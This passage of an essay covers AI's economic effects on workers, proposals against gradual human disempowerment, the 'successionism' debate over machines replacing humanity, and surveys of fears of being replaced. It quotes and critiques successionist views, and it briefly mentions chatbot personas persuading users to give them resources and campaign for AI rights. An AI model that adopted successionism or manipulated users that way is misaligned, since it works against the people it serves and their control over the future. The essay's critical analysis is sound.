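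Taxes could support people who own nothing, and might not have to be high. If machines made the economy ten times as large, a tax of 5 percent of output would raise the equivalent of half of everything the country produces today. Whether people received that money would depend on how much influence they had over the government.

Pensioners are an encouraging, if imperfect, counterexample to the idea that governments look after only those whose labour they need. They mostly do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. But most pensioners earned their claims while they were working, and the younger voters who pay for them expect to be old one day.

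Laws protect weak people from strong ones. A property company cannot take a widow's house just because it could use the house more profitably. This protection depends on enforcement. Governments have seized property and revoked rights before, and they would find it easier if the courts and the police were mostly machines under their command.

Some customers will also want the work done by a person. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any lack of human warmth, and asks whether anyone would insist on an ordinary therapist if a tireless team of superhuman ones were available. People still watch humans play chess, though, which suggests that he goes too far. Where customers want a human being, no amount of compute is a substitute, and the wage ceiling no longer applies. It is unclear how many jobs are like that. Similar demand for horses, mostly for riding, racing and showing,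 sustains between six and seven million of them in the United States, but that is only about a quarter of the number its farms had in 1915.

AI systems could also work for the people they might otherwise displace. A loyal and capable assistant could explain a new law, point out a manipulative advertisement, or help thousands of tenants bargain together. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among their remedies, but they do not think it is enough for every system to do what its user wants. A landlord's assistant would be as loyal as a tenant's, and the landlord could probably afford a better one. Assistants would protect people equally only if people had roughly equal access to compute.

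### Young workers and the labour statistics

The largest body of evidence on who is losing work to AI comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used its records on between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. The paper divided occupations into five groups by how far language models could help with their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

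Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Young workers lost ground mainly because companies hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The decline was greatest in jobs where people used AI to do tasks for them. In jobs where they mostly used it to improve their own work, employment held steady or rose.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they tested several other explanations. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the result, nor did excluding technology companies. Controlling for education changed it much more. In one version of the analysis, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9 points after controlling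 for the share of graduates in each occupation, and with all the controls it was 8 points and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may affect graduates most, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the analysis is supposed to isolate.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. IT之家's *澳大利亚央行研究*, a Chinese news report on an Australian central bank study and related research, describes an analysis by Morgan Frank and colleagues of 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and American unemployment data. They found that occupations exposed to AI were already in trouble in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain a decline that began then, but they explain less well why the American gap was still widening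 in 2026.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The German institute ifo found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 14 percent since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8 percent. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that companies using AI intensively employed about as many people as other companies.

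In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell less in jobs more vulnerable to AI. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 3.2 to 3 percent in those jobs and from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI. Infobae notes that the EU agency Eurofound also found no disproportionate effect on the young. In the United States, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026.

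These results can be reconciled. Companies can hire fewer junior programmers without measurably raising national unemployment, because there are not many junior programmers and some of them find other work. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, especially in the United States, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports a YouGov survey in which about 3 percent of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, but that figure would not count people who never got an interview.

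AI is already common at work, so a lack of users does not explain its small overall effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to half of American workers use it. In a Danish study of 25,000 workers described by IT之家, 64 percent used it and saved an average of 2.8 percent of their working time. The researchers found no measurable change in wages or hours. Using AI for an occasional email is very different from handing a whole job over to it. Anthropic has handed over much more work than most companies, and the junior share of its technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 percent since early 2025. Anthropic builds AI, so its hiring may show what is coming elsewhere, or it may be unusual.

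Where figures exist, new jobs have made up for only part of the loss. In Britain, one in six advertisements for junior posts in occupations strongly affected by AI now mentions AI, twice the share of a year ago, according to figures from the job site Indeed cited in iDNES.cz's *Kdo neumí s AI, má smůlu*. Growth in these advertisements has offset only a third of the fall in other junior posts.

At most, these figures show that AI is taking over some tasks and that this is harming beginners. If people were becoming obsolete, experienced workers would also lose jobs or pay, workers who changed occupations would find machines there too, and labour's share of national income would keep falling. None of the studies found anything like that. But good figures today are weak evidence about the long run, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise for years before they collapse. Employment statistics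 also don't measure who makes the decisions, and a government could hand its most important judgements to machines while everyone still had a job.

A shortage of people experienced enough to check what the machines are doing could arrive much sooner. Most senior engineers, lawyers and accountants learned their trade as juniors. If companies stop training beginners because AI does beginners' work, they may face this shortage in twenty years.

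### Proposals for the transition

Economists and AI researchers have proposed very different remedies, partly because they are trying to protect different things.

| Proposal | What people would keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary taxes on automation | Time to retrain or retire | Retraining helps only if there are other jobs to move to |
| A universal income, paid from taxes | Income | People depend on a state that no longer depends on them |
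| Public ownership of compute | Income, and possibly a say in how society uses machines | Whoever manages the compute gains great power |
| Human approval of important decisions, and limits on what AI systems may own | Control over those decisions | Companies and countries gain by evading the rules |
| An AI delegate for every person | The ability to understand and bargain | Richer people can buy better delegates |
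| Faster and more representative democracy | Control of the state | AI systems may shape what voters want |

Restrepo and Nils Lehr argued in 2022 that a temporary tax on a new technology can be worth its cost because it slows the change and gives workers time to adjust. Such a tax would help if machines took over some occupations one after another and left others alone, but it would only postpone the problem if machines were going to do everything.

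For that case, Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land or minerals, and sharing out what it earns. Both could give a household the same amount of money, but they differ in how easily a government could take it away. A parliament can cut a benefit in its next budget, whereas if citizens held legal title to a share of the compute, it would have to confiscate that share. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but its politicians have reduced the payment several times, so even a popular fund needs firm legal protection.

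Neither arrangement would give people much influence over what the machines do. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want rules that keep people in charge of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important fields, and AI systems whose work people can understand. They admit that these measures would probably be stopgaps. The more a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by having an employee approve the machine's decisions without reading them. A country that kept the rules while its rivals did not might also fall behind, so the larger economies would have to agree on them.

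Drago and Laine relied more on spreading AI widely. They wanted governments to guard against AI catastrophes without concentrating the technology in a few hands, developers to build tools that make ordinary people more productive, and democracies to strengthen their institutions before the economic pressure arrives. Spreading AI conflicts to some extent with controlling it, because a capable system available to everyone is also available to criminals. Wide access would also not keep human work valuable for long if the tools later did the work without their users.

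Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They recommend that governments at least begin to measure it, for example by tracking how much of national output AI systems produce and how many major corporate decisions they make. Governments would still have to decide when to act, and waiting for clear evidence of obsolescence would weaken people's bargaining position. Workers can strike and taxpayers can bargain only while somebody needs what they provide, so they are more likely to win a secure share of the income from machines now than after their own work has lost its value.

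## The dispute over accepting machine successors, 2015 to 2026

Kulveit and colleagues treat the gradual loss of human influence as a disaster that governments should try to prevent. But some people who build or invest in AI expect machines to succeed humanity and think this would be acceptable or even good, a view now known as successionism. Asimov suggested as much in 1977, and Moravec and Minsky tried to make the idea easier to accept by calling the machines our children. More recent defenders rely mainly on three other claims: that succession is inevitable, that machines would have better lives or do more good than people, and that preferring human beings is a prejudice.

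### An argument at a party

The charge of prejudice became famous through a quarrel between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. By several accounts, Page called Musk a "specieist" (usually spelled "speciesist") for putting people ahead of digital life. The word comes from debates about animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 to describe giving a creature's suffering less weight because of its species.

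The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, described the argument in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In his account, Page argued late into the night that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that things would almost certainly go well if people left digital minds free, while Musk kept asking Page how he could be so sure. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the argument at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that it took place at Musk's 44th birthday in 2015, a three-day celebration in the Napa Valley that IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* also describes.

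Musk gave his own version under oath on 28 April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded with Sam Altman and others. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the jury (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The story suited his claim that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose of benefiting humanity.

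None of these accounts comes from Page. They agree enough that he probably used the word, but they are poor evidence of exactly what he believed. In the Times's version, he predicted that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win, which is different from hoping that people would die out.

### Whether it matters that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is the best-known defender of the claim that AI will succeed humanity whether or not people want it to. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning. In July 2023 he wrote, in announcing a talk for a conference in Shanghai, that people should "prepare for, but not fear" this succession.

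Sutton set out the argument in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. First, he said, no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can settle how the world should develop. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that power will pass to AI systems or to AI-augmented people.

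The first three steps of Sutton's argument are plausible, although countries without a common government have agreed on some limits to weapons. The last is weaker. As Sutton noted in the same interview, most of humanity has no influence over who controls atomic bombs, but the people who control them did not gain that power by being the most intelligent people alive. His conclusion also includes augmented people, who might still count as human, so machines would not necessarily replace us even if every step is right.

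Even if machines will inevitably replace people, that does not make the replacement good. Everyone alive today is going to die, and we do not conclude that death is good or that doctors should stop treating patients. If Sutton's forecast is right, his advice to prepare for succession is sound, but his advice not to fear it needs a separate reason.

Some people who share the forecast do fear it. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory who thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence and that an AI system, with luck a benevolent one, will rule us all. He calls this "not my preferred outcome", but thinks it much better than everyone dying.

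Sutton gives several reasons to be more cheerful. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he describes AI as the next big step in the development of the universe and recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that the change from living things, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to machines that understand and redesign themselves is one of four great stages in the history of the universe. But a later stage need not be better, either in evolution or in the universe, where most stars end as slowly cooling remnants.

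Sutton also thinks that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but not this attitude. He pointed out that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar still had good reason to ask what would come next before joining a revolution. Sutton replied that it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. This is a fair warning to anyone planning the distant future, but it applies at least as much to a laboratory that builds humanity's successor, since the laboratory imposes much more on everyone else than the people who ask it to wait.

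In the same conversation, Sutton said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in a *Wall Street Journal* essay of October 2025, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. The writer asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity, and he answered that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". That does not address people's usual objection to being killed, which is not about their DNA. He has also been inconsistent about how well succession will go. He told Patel that the outcomes could be bad as well as good, but according to NUS News, he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents, which he thought were several decades away, would be an "unalloyed good".

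### Lives better than ours

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argued for succession without claiming it was inevitable. He thought that once people can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote our resources to these creatures.

Two of his assumptions are about technology. The first is that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally important way, including the capacity for consciousness, love and happiness. The second is that leaving out our worst traits will be fairly easy. Evolution shaped human beings for survival, not well-being, so we age, treat one another cruelly and want things we cannot have. Artificial creatures could avoid all of this.

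Shiller's moral premise is that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations if we can do so while giving up comparatively little ourselves, even if our choice changes who those future beings are. The last clause concerns a well-known puzzle. Suppose a generation burns coal freely and leaves its great-grandchildren a hotter and poorer world. A different energy policy would have changed where people lived and whom they married, so different great-grandchildren would have existed. Those who do exist cannot complain that the coal made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. Yet most people think burning it was wrong, which suggests that we have reasons to care how well future lives go, no matter who lives them. Shiller argued that nobody has found a good way to limit those reasons to avoiding harm, so they must also be reasons to provide benefits.

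He did not propose to force anyone, and people who wanted children could have them. Humanity could dwindle, with each generation smaller than the last, and the final generation would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. He left open whether replacement was a duty or merely "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". If diversity mattered, a token number of people could live on in small communities, which sounds much like Asimov's reservations.

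Medicine might improve people until their lives were as good as the machines', but Shiller thought building machines from scratch would be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. Even perfected people would need a lot of food and space, and he thought the same resources would support more machines.

This is the weakest part of the argument, because it requires people and machines to compete for the same resources. Machines could instead move into space, as Moravec expected, and if they left us the Earth, they would give up only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Unless the machines had to stay on Earth, Shiller's premises would support creating them alongside us but give hardly any reason for us to disappear.

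Living people might also lose much more than he supposed. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined a world in which everybody became infertile but nobody died any earlier. He argued that people would lose motivation for much of what they do, from cancer research to political reform, because much of it is worth doing only if others will be there to benefit. Artificial successors might carry on some of our projects, but they would have no need for others, such as finding a cure for cancer.

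The deeper disagreement is over whose well-being counts. If we count value impersonally, a world is better when it contains more well-being, whoever enjoys it, so a happy machine can make up for a missing child. If we count only effects on particular individuals, a machine that is never built loses nothing, because it never exists, and the happiness it might have had gives a couple no reason to forgo having a child. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed this second view in 1973, when he said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

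Shiller could reply with the coal example. People who count only effects on particular individuals find it hard to explain what is wrong with burning the coal, and philosophers have not resolved this problem. But the example supports less than he needs. It concerns a generation that enriches itself and leaves a ruined world to whoever comes next, and we can condemn that without believing a generation must choose its successors by how happy they would be. Most people think parents should give their children a good start without thinking gloomy couples should leave parenthood to cheerful ones.

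### What would make a successor worthy

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises symposiums about a "worthy successor", which he thinks should have more than a pleasant life. It would be an intelligence so capable and wise that we would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". The definition appears in a report, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, on a symposium held in a thirty-million-dollar mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge.

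Faggella argued there that a worthy successor must be conscious and must be able to keep developing and discover new kinds of experience and value. He called this second condition "autopoiesis", a biological term meaning self-creation. He also called the current race to build powerful machines reckless. At a later symposium, which Sigal Samuel describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further.

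These conditions make succession more attractive in principle but harder to carry out. Nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness. A language model can describe a toothache vividly whether or not it feels pain, because it learned from what people have written. Asking whether we would gladly prefer the machine is no better a test, since a machine could pass it merely by being persuasive. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes this objection in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He notes that some chatbot characters running on OpenAI's GPT-4o had already persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights, though hardly anyone would want GPT-4o to run the future.

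Doubt about whether the machines would be conscious is not enough to defeat the impersonal case for replacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Earth could support either ten billion people, whose lives are worth 60 each, or a hundred billion machines, whose lives are worth 90 each if they are conscious and nothing if they are not. The total is 600 billion for the people and 9,000 billion for the machines if they are conscious. On a simple calculation, replacement is therefore better if the chance that the machines are conscious is above about 7 percent.

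The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. People could study the question for another century and still hand over the Earth if machines turn out to be conscious, since the planet should remain habitable for several hundred million years. If they hand it over now to machines that turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to notice the mistake. Kulveit, who thinks successionism is false and dangerous, accepts that a wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover after long reflection, which he contrasts with a handover that happens because nobody could stop competing.

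### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Most people now agree that it is wrong to count someone's suffering for less because of race or sex, and many would say the same about species. Page's insult extends this to machines. By that reasoning, if a machine had a mind like ours, running on silicon should matter no more than skin colour, and anyone who put people first would be a bigot. Shiller similarly compared our attachment to our own species to well-known biases in favour of one's own sex or race.

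This is right about how to treat such a machine. If it could suffer, torturing it would be wrong whatever it ran on. But even if machines were our moral equals and had a claim to part of the future, people would keep their own claim and would not have to make way for them. No one who rejects racism thinks that a small nation should die out so that happier foreigners can have its land, and rejecting racism is supposed to rule out such proposals.

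The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference itself in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. He argued that neither human beings nor anything else is important to the universe, which has no point of view from which we could matter less than something better. Things matter to us, and when we ask what we should do, we ask as human beings.

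Successionists often appeal to such a point of view. Sutton asked Patel's audience to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe", and Faggella told his audience in New York to ask "the cosmic questions" instead of tying morality to 23 chromosomes. If Williams was right, they were only describing what they prefer. Samuel replies similarly in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us." This reply works well against appeals to the cosmos but less well against Shiller, because conscious machines would be someone too, and their lives would be valuable to them.

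Williams also thought that preferring humans differs from racism in how people justify it. Racists seldom treat "he's black" as a complete reason to mistreat a man. They add false claims that black people are stupid or dishonest. But "she's a human being" is a complete reason to pull a stranger out of a river, and doesn't rely on an unstated belief about how clever humans are.

Near the end of the essay, Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and well-informed aliens who concluded that our part of the universe would be better off without us. He thought that if some people agreed with the aliens, the rest of us could reasonably ask those people, "Which side are you on?"

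People have also asked that question before driving out their neighbours, so loyalty cannot excuse everything loyal people want to do. A father may feed his own children before a stranger's, but he may not rob the stranger to do it. Similarly, people could refuse to be replaced without claiming a right to build machines that suffer. Williams offers nothing to persuade someone who feels no loyalty to humanity, but he convincingly answers the charge that those who feel it are irrational.

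### Two ways for humanity to end

Asimov imagined computers letting humanity dwindle by attrition, which seems much less terrible than extermination. The same conscious, flourishing machines could inherit the Earth in either of two ways. In one, eight billion people live comfortably and freely choose to have few children, so each generation is half the size of the one before. After 23 generations, or about 700 years, fewer than a thousand people remain. In the other, the machines kill everybody painlessly in an afternoon.

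| Consideration | People dwindle by choice | Machines kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Succession is inevitable | Neither good nor bad | Neither good nor bad |
| Total well-being, counted impersonally | Good, if the machines' lives are better | Good, and possibly better, because it happens sooner |
| Preferring humans is a prejudice | No special loss | Wrong, as killing any beings with such minds would be |
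| Harm to people who already exist | Small, if the last generations live well | Enormous |
| Consent | No objection, if people really chose it | None given |
| Loyalty to humanity | Something to regret, and perhaps to prevent | Something to fight |

Counting well-being impersonally wrongly favors the second story. Both stories end with the same machines, but in the second they have the whole planet 700 years earlier. The deaths count against it, but they weigh little against the well-being of all later generations of machines. Shiller rules out force, and he takes low cost to mean that the last people could live in relative comfort. But his principle requires only that the cost to us be *comparatively* low, and almost any cost is low compared with a benefit that could continue for millions of years. He needs a separate rule against killing people for the greater good. Anyone who accepts such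 a rule concedes that well-being is not all that counts, which makes it harder to dismiss people's wish to have descendants.

Consent explains the difference better, although the gentler story involves less of it than it seems to. Couples choose how many children to have without anyone choosing the end of humanity. South Korean couples now have fewer than one child on average, partly because of the price of housing, but they have not collectively decided that Korea should end. If machines had bid up the price of land until few people could afford a family, the result would hardly be voluntary.

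Humanity would also dwindle to nothing only if nearly everyone went along with it. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a community that doubles in size each generation while the rest of humanity halves. After five generations, or about 150 years, the community has 256 million members and everyone else numbers 250 million, and from then on the human population grows again. Humanity would die out only if all such communities changed their minds or somebody stopped them, and stopping them would make the gentle scenario much more like the violent one.

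Kulveit writes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring succession about are force and trickery. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the same problem of consent with a joke in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* After mentioning people who think the planet would be better off with only AI systems on it, he said he disagreed and told the audience, "we could take a vote on that".

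If everyone did agree and the last people were content, the dwindling of humanity would wrong no one, but it could still be a loss. Linguists regret the death of a language even when its last speakers freely chose to teach their children another.

### Who holds the view

The symposium that Samuel attended took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. The organisers let her name only the keynote speakers. A researcher from a major AI company told her that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." Libraries preserve the human spirit in much the same way, but they are a poor substitute for living people.

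The guests wanted different things. Some hoped to merge with machines and keep some version of humanity going. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson, which suggests that Faggella does not think his own side is large.

Samuel believes that the view is becoming highly influential. Part of her evidence is effective accelerationism, a movement founded by the physicist Guillaume Verdon in 2022 to develop AI as fast as possible. Verdon has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning living tissue. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has praised its thinkers, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. This is good evidence that successionists have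 powerful supporters, but weaker evidence that those supporters share their view, because people can want faster AI for many reasons, including profit.

Kulveit tried to explain why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. Most people building advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also like to think of themselves as good. Even without a catastrophe, it is sad to imagine machines surpassing everything one is proud of, and people brought up to believe in technological progress do not want to oppose it. Successionism removes all this discomfort by letting believers see themselves as heroes on the right side of history, working towards a good future. Kulveit expected people to assemble versions of it from familiar ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the struggle against prejudice and the belief that history has a direction. AI systems might spread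 it too, since a chatbot that seems conscious and in need of protection can win over users who will argue on its behalf.

This is a plausible account of why some developers find the view comforting, but it has no bearing on whether they are wrong. Several readers made this point in the LessWrong discussion of *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. One said that people could explain the fear of AI catastrophe in the same way, as the pleasure of knowing a momentous secret. Kulveit appears to have replied that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind, and that those who examine the arguments find clear mistakes. But Shiller, a philosopher, endorsed one form of successionism in a respected journal, and if he made mistakes, they are not obvious.

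Leading developers have made conflicting statements. In 2017 Altman wrote that humanity could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with the machines. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over control. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he has since written that OpenAI wants to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them". Sutton has become a developer himself by co-founding Oak Lab. Its goal, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, is a mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, as a brain does.

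Musk, whom Page had accused of preferring people, wrote in 2014 that he hoped we were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026, five months after his testimony, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Émile Torres, 2026) reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus took this to mean Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That is the natural reading of the metaphor, since a bootloader has nothing to do once it has finished. But Musk did not say that people should die out, and a one-line post is weak evidence that he had changed his mind so much.

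Nobody appears to have counted successionists. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has recalled that more than 5 percent of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction argued that it would be morally acceptable for AI to cause it, and about another 5 percent argued that it would be good. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), David Shapiro, a former believer, describes the movement as growing but still small.

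Some indirect evidence suggests that accepting machine successors is rare even among people who are relaxed about AI. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about what would happen and why. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. But guests often left their values unstated, and one podcast's guests are not a representative sample of the AI industry.

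Any count would also depend on the definition. Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the term covers too few people. Many technologists reject handing the world to machines but hope to upload their minds or merge with AI, and expect the resulting beings to take over from biological humans. For someone who wants neither, the difference may not matter much. Even a very small number of believers could matter, because few people can build the most advanced AI systems. In a June 2026 interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that the personal beliefs of those few may decide matters for a whole civilisation.

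## What people fear about being replaced, 2016 to 2026

A few people build advanced AI, but everyone else will have to live with it, and many of them are afraid. Asimov thought people fear being supplanted by machines more than being injured by them, but his only evidence was myths and stories. Psychologists and pollsters have since questioned thousands of people, though few of their questions distinguish between the two fears.

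### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge sorted the hopes and fears they found in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines, and paired each hope with a fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life free of work but fear becoming redundant ("obsolescence"). They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing one another ("alienation"). They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will turn on them ("uprising").

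Asimov's fear of supplantation covers both obsolescence and uprising, which can happen separately. Machines could make everyone redundant without disobeying an order, or they could seize power and keep people at work. The fear of obsolescence is hard to remove partly because a machine that frees people from work also makes them unnecessary as workers.

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed the British public about all eight ideas, using 1,078 members of an online panel and weighting their answers to represent the population. The 85 percent who had heard of AI scored each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited. An idea counts as likely if people gave it 8 to 10 on a similar scale of likelihood.

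| What AI might do | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence: make us over-reliant on machines and replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Alienation: cater to our desires so well that we prefer AI to human interaction | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Uprising: enable computers to become more powerful than us | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Inhumanity: enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 38% | 8% | 12% |
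| Dominance: strengthen our military power with smarter weapons | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Gratification: become the perfect friend, ready to meet our every desire | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Immortality: revolutionise medicine so that we could live forever | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Ease: make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 13% | 29% | 48% |

Obsolescence worried more people than uprising did, but the average scores for both rounded to 3. The description of obsolescence also mentions relationships and socialising, so a parent whose son talked only to a chatbot might have given it a low score without thinking about jobs. Cave and colleagues acknowledged that they had mistakenly let obsolescence and alienation overlap.

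The survey doesn't show whether Asimov ranked the fears correctly, because none of its eight descriptions mentions a machine hurting anyone. Even the "uprising" description mentions only computers becoming more powerful than us, and the item about weapons, which comes closest to physical danger, presents them as a benefit. But the results support his view that harmless machines can frighten people. Nearly three times as many respondents were concerned about a perfect artificial friend as were excited about one.

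### Threats to safety, jobs and human uniqueness

Psychologists who study relations between groups distinguish realistic threats, which endanger a group's safety, jobs or resources, from identity threats, which endanger its sense of being distinct. Several have tested whether people see robots as both kinds of threat.

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with a robot. The robot was either Geminoid HI-2, an android with skin and hair made to look like its engineer, or NAO, which has a human shape but is easy to tell from a person. In half the films, the robot and the narrator claimed that such robots could outperform people at tennis, weightlifting, chess and problem-solving. In the other half, they listed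 the same abilities without comparing robots with people.

When viewers heard that robots could outperform people, those who had watched the android felt more threatened than those who had watched NAO. They saw robots in general as a greater danger to jobs, safety and human uniqueness, and were less willing to support robotics research. Among viewers who had not heard this, the threat they felt did not differ significantly between the two robots. Being surpassed seems to trouble people more when the robot looks like a person, which fits Asimov's comparison with a father whose son takes his place.

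Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, varied the robots' independence instead. American participants watched films of either robots that could supposedly ignore human commands or robots that could only follow them. The independent robots increased both kinds of perceived threat, as well as opposition to robotics research. The researchers estimated that both threats contributed to the change in attitudes, but that the realistic threat often contributed more. This estimate is less certain than the main result because the researchers could randomly assign which film participants watched, but not how threatened they felt.

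The stronger role of realistic threats is not clear evidence against Asimov, because the category doesn't match his distinction. A robot that takes a welder's job and one that breaks his arm both pose realistic threats, but only the second injures him in Asimov's sense. A better comparison would leave jobs out. Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, came closer to this with a laboratory study of 125 people that considered physical safety alongside human uniqueness. Concerns of both kinds predicted how threatened people felt, but this correlation doesn't show which concern people would have without the other.

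*Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, a newer paper, separates the fear of replacement into job insecurity, threats to professional identity and threats to meaningfulness. A translator who now corrects a machine's drafts might keep her salary but no longer feel like a translator or find the work worth doing, a loss that unemployment figures would not measure.

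Other recent studies also find that human uniqueness matters, but not that it is the main fear. In *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025), people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were less willing to accept generative AI as a colleague, but the emotional side of dealing with AI mattered more. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* covers six studies and distinguishes threats to uniqueness from realistic threats. In the study that measured uniqueness threat, people answered questions about it only after saying whether they would work with the robot, so those who refused might have reported a greater threat to justify their refusal.

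People may also change their minds about what makes them special. Xu et al. (2025) proposed that people who think robots can act for themselves may come to see that ability as a less important part of being human. Something similar seems to have happened with chess, which few people now treat as proof of a superior mind. If this happens generally, people could become less afraid of losing their uniqueness as machines improve, but they would still fear losing their income.

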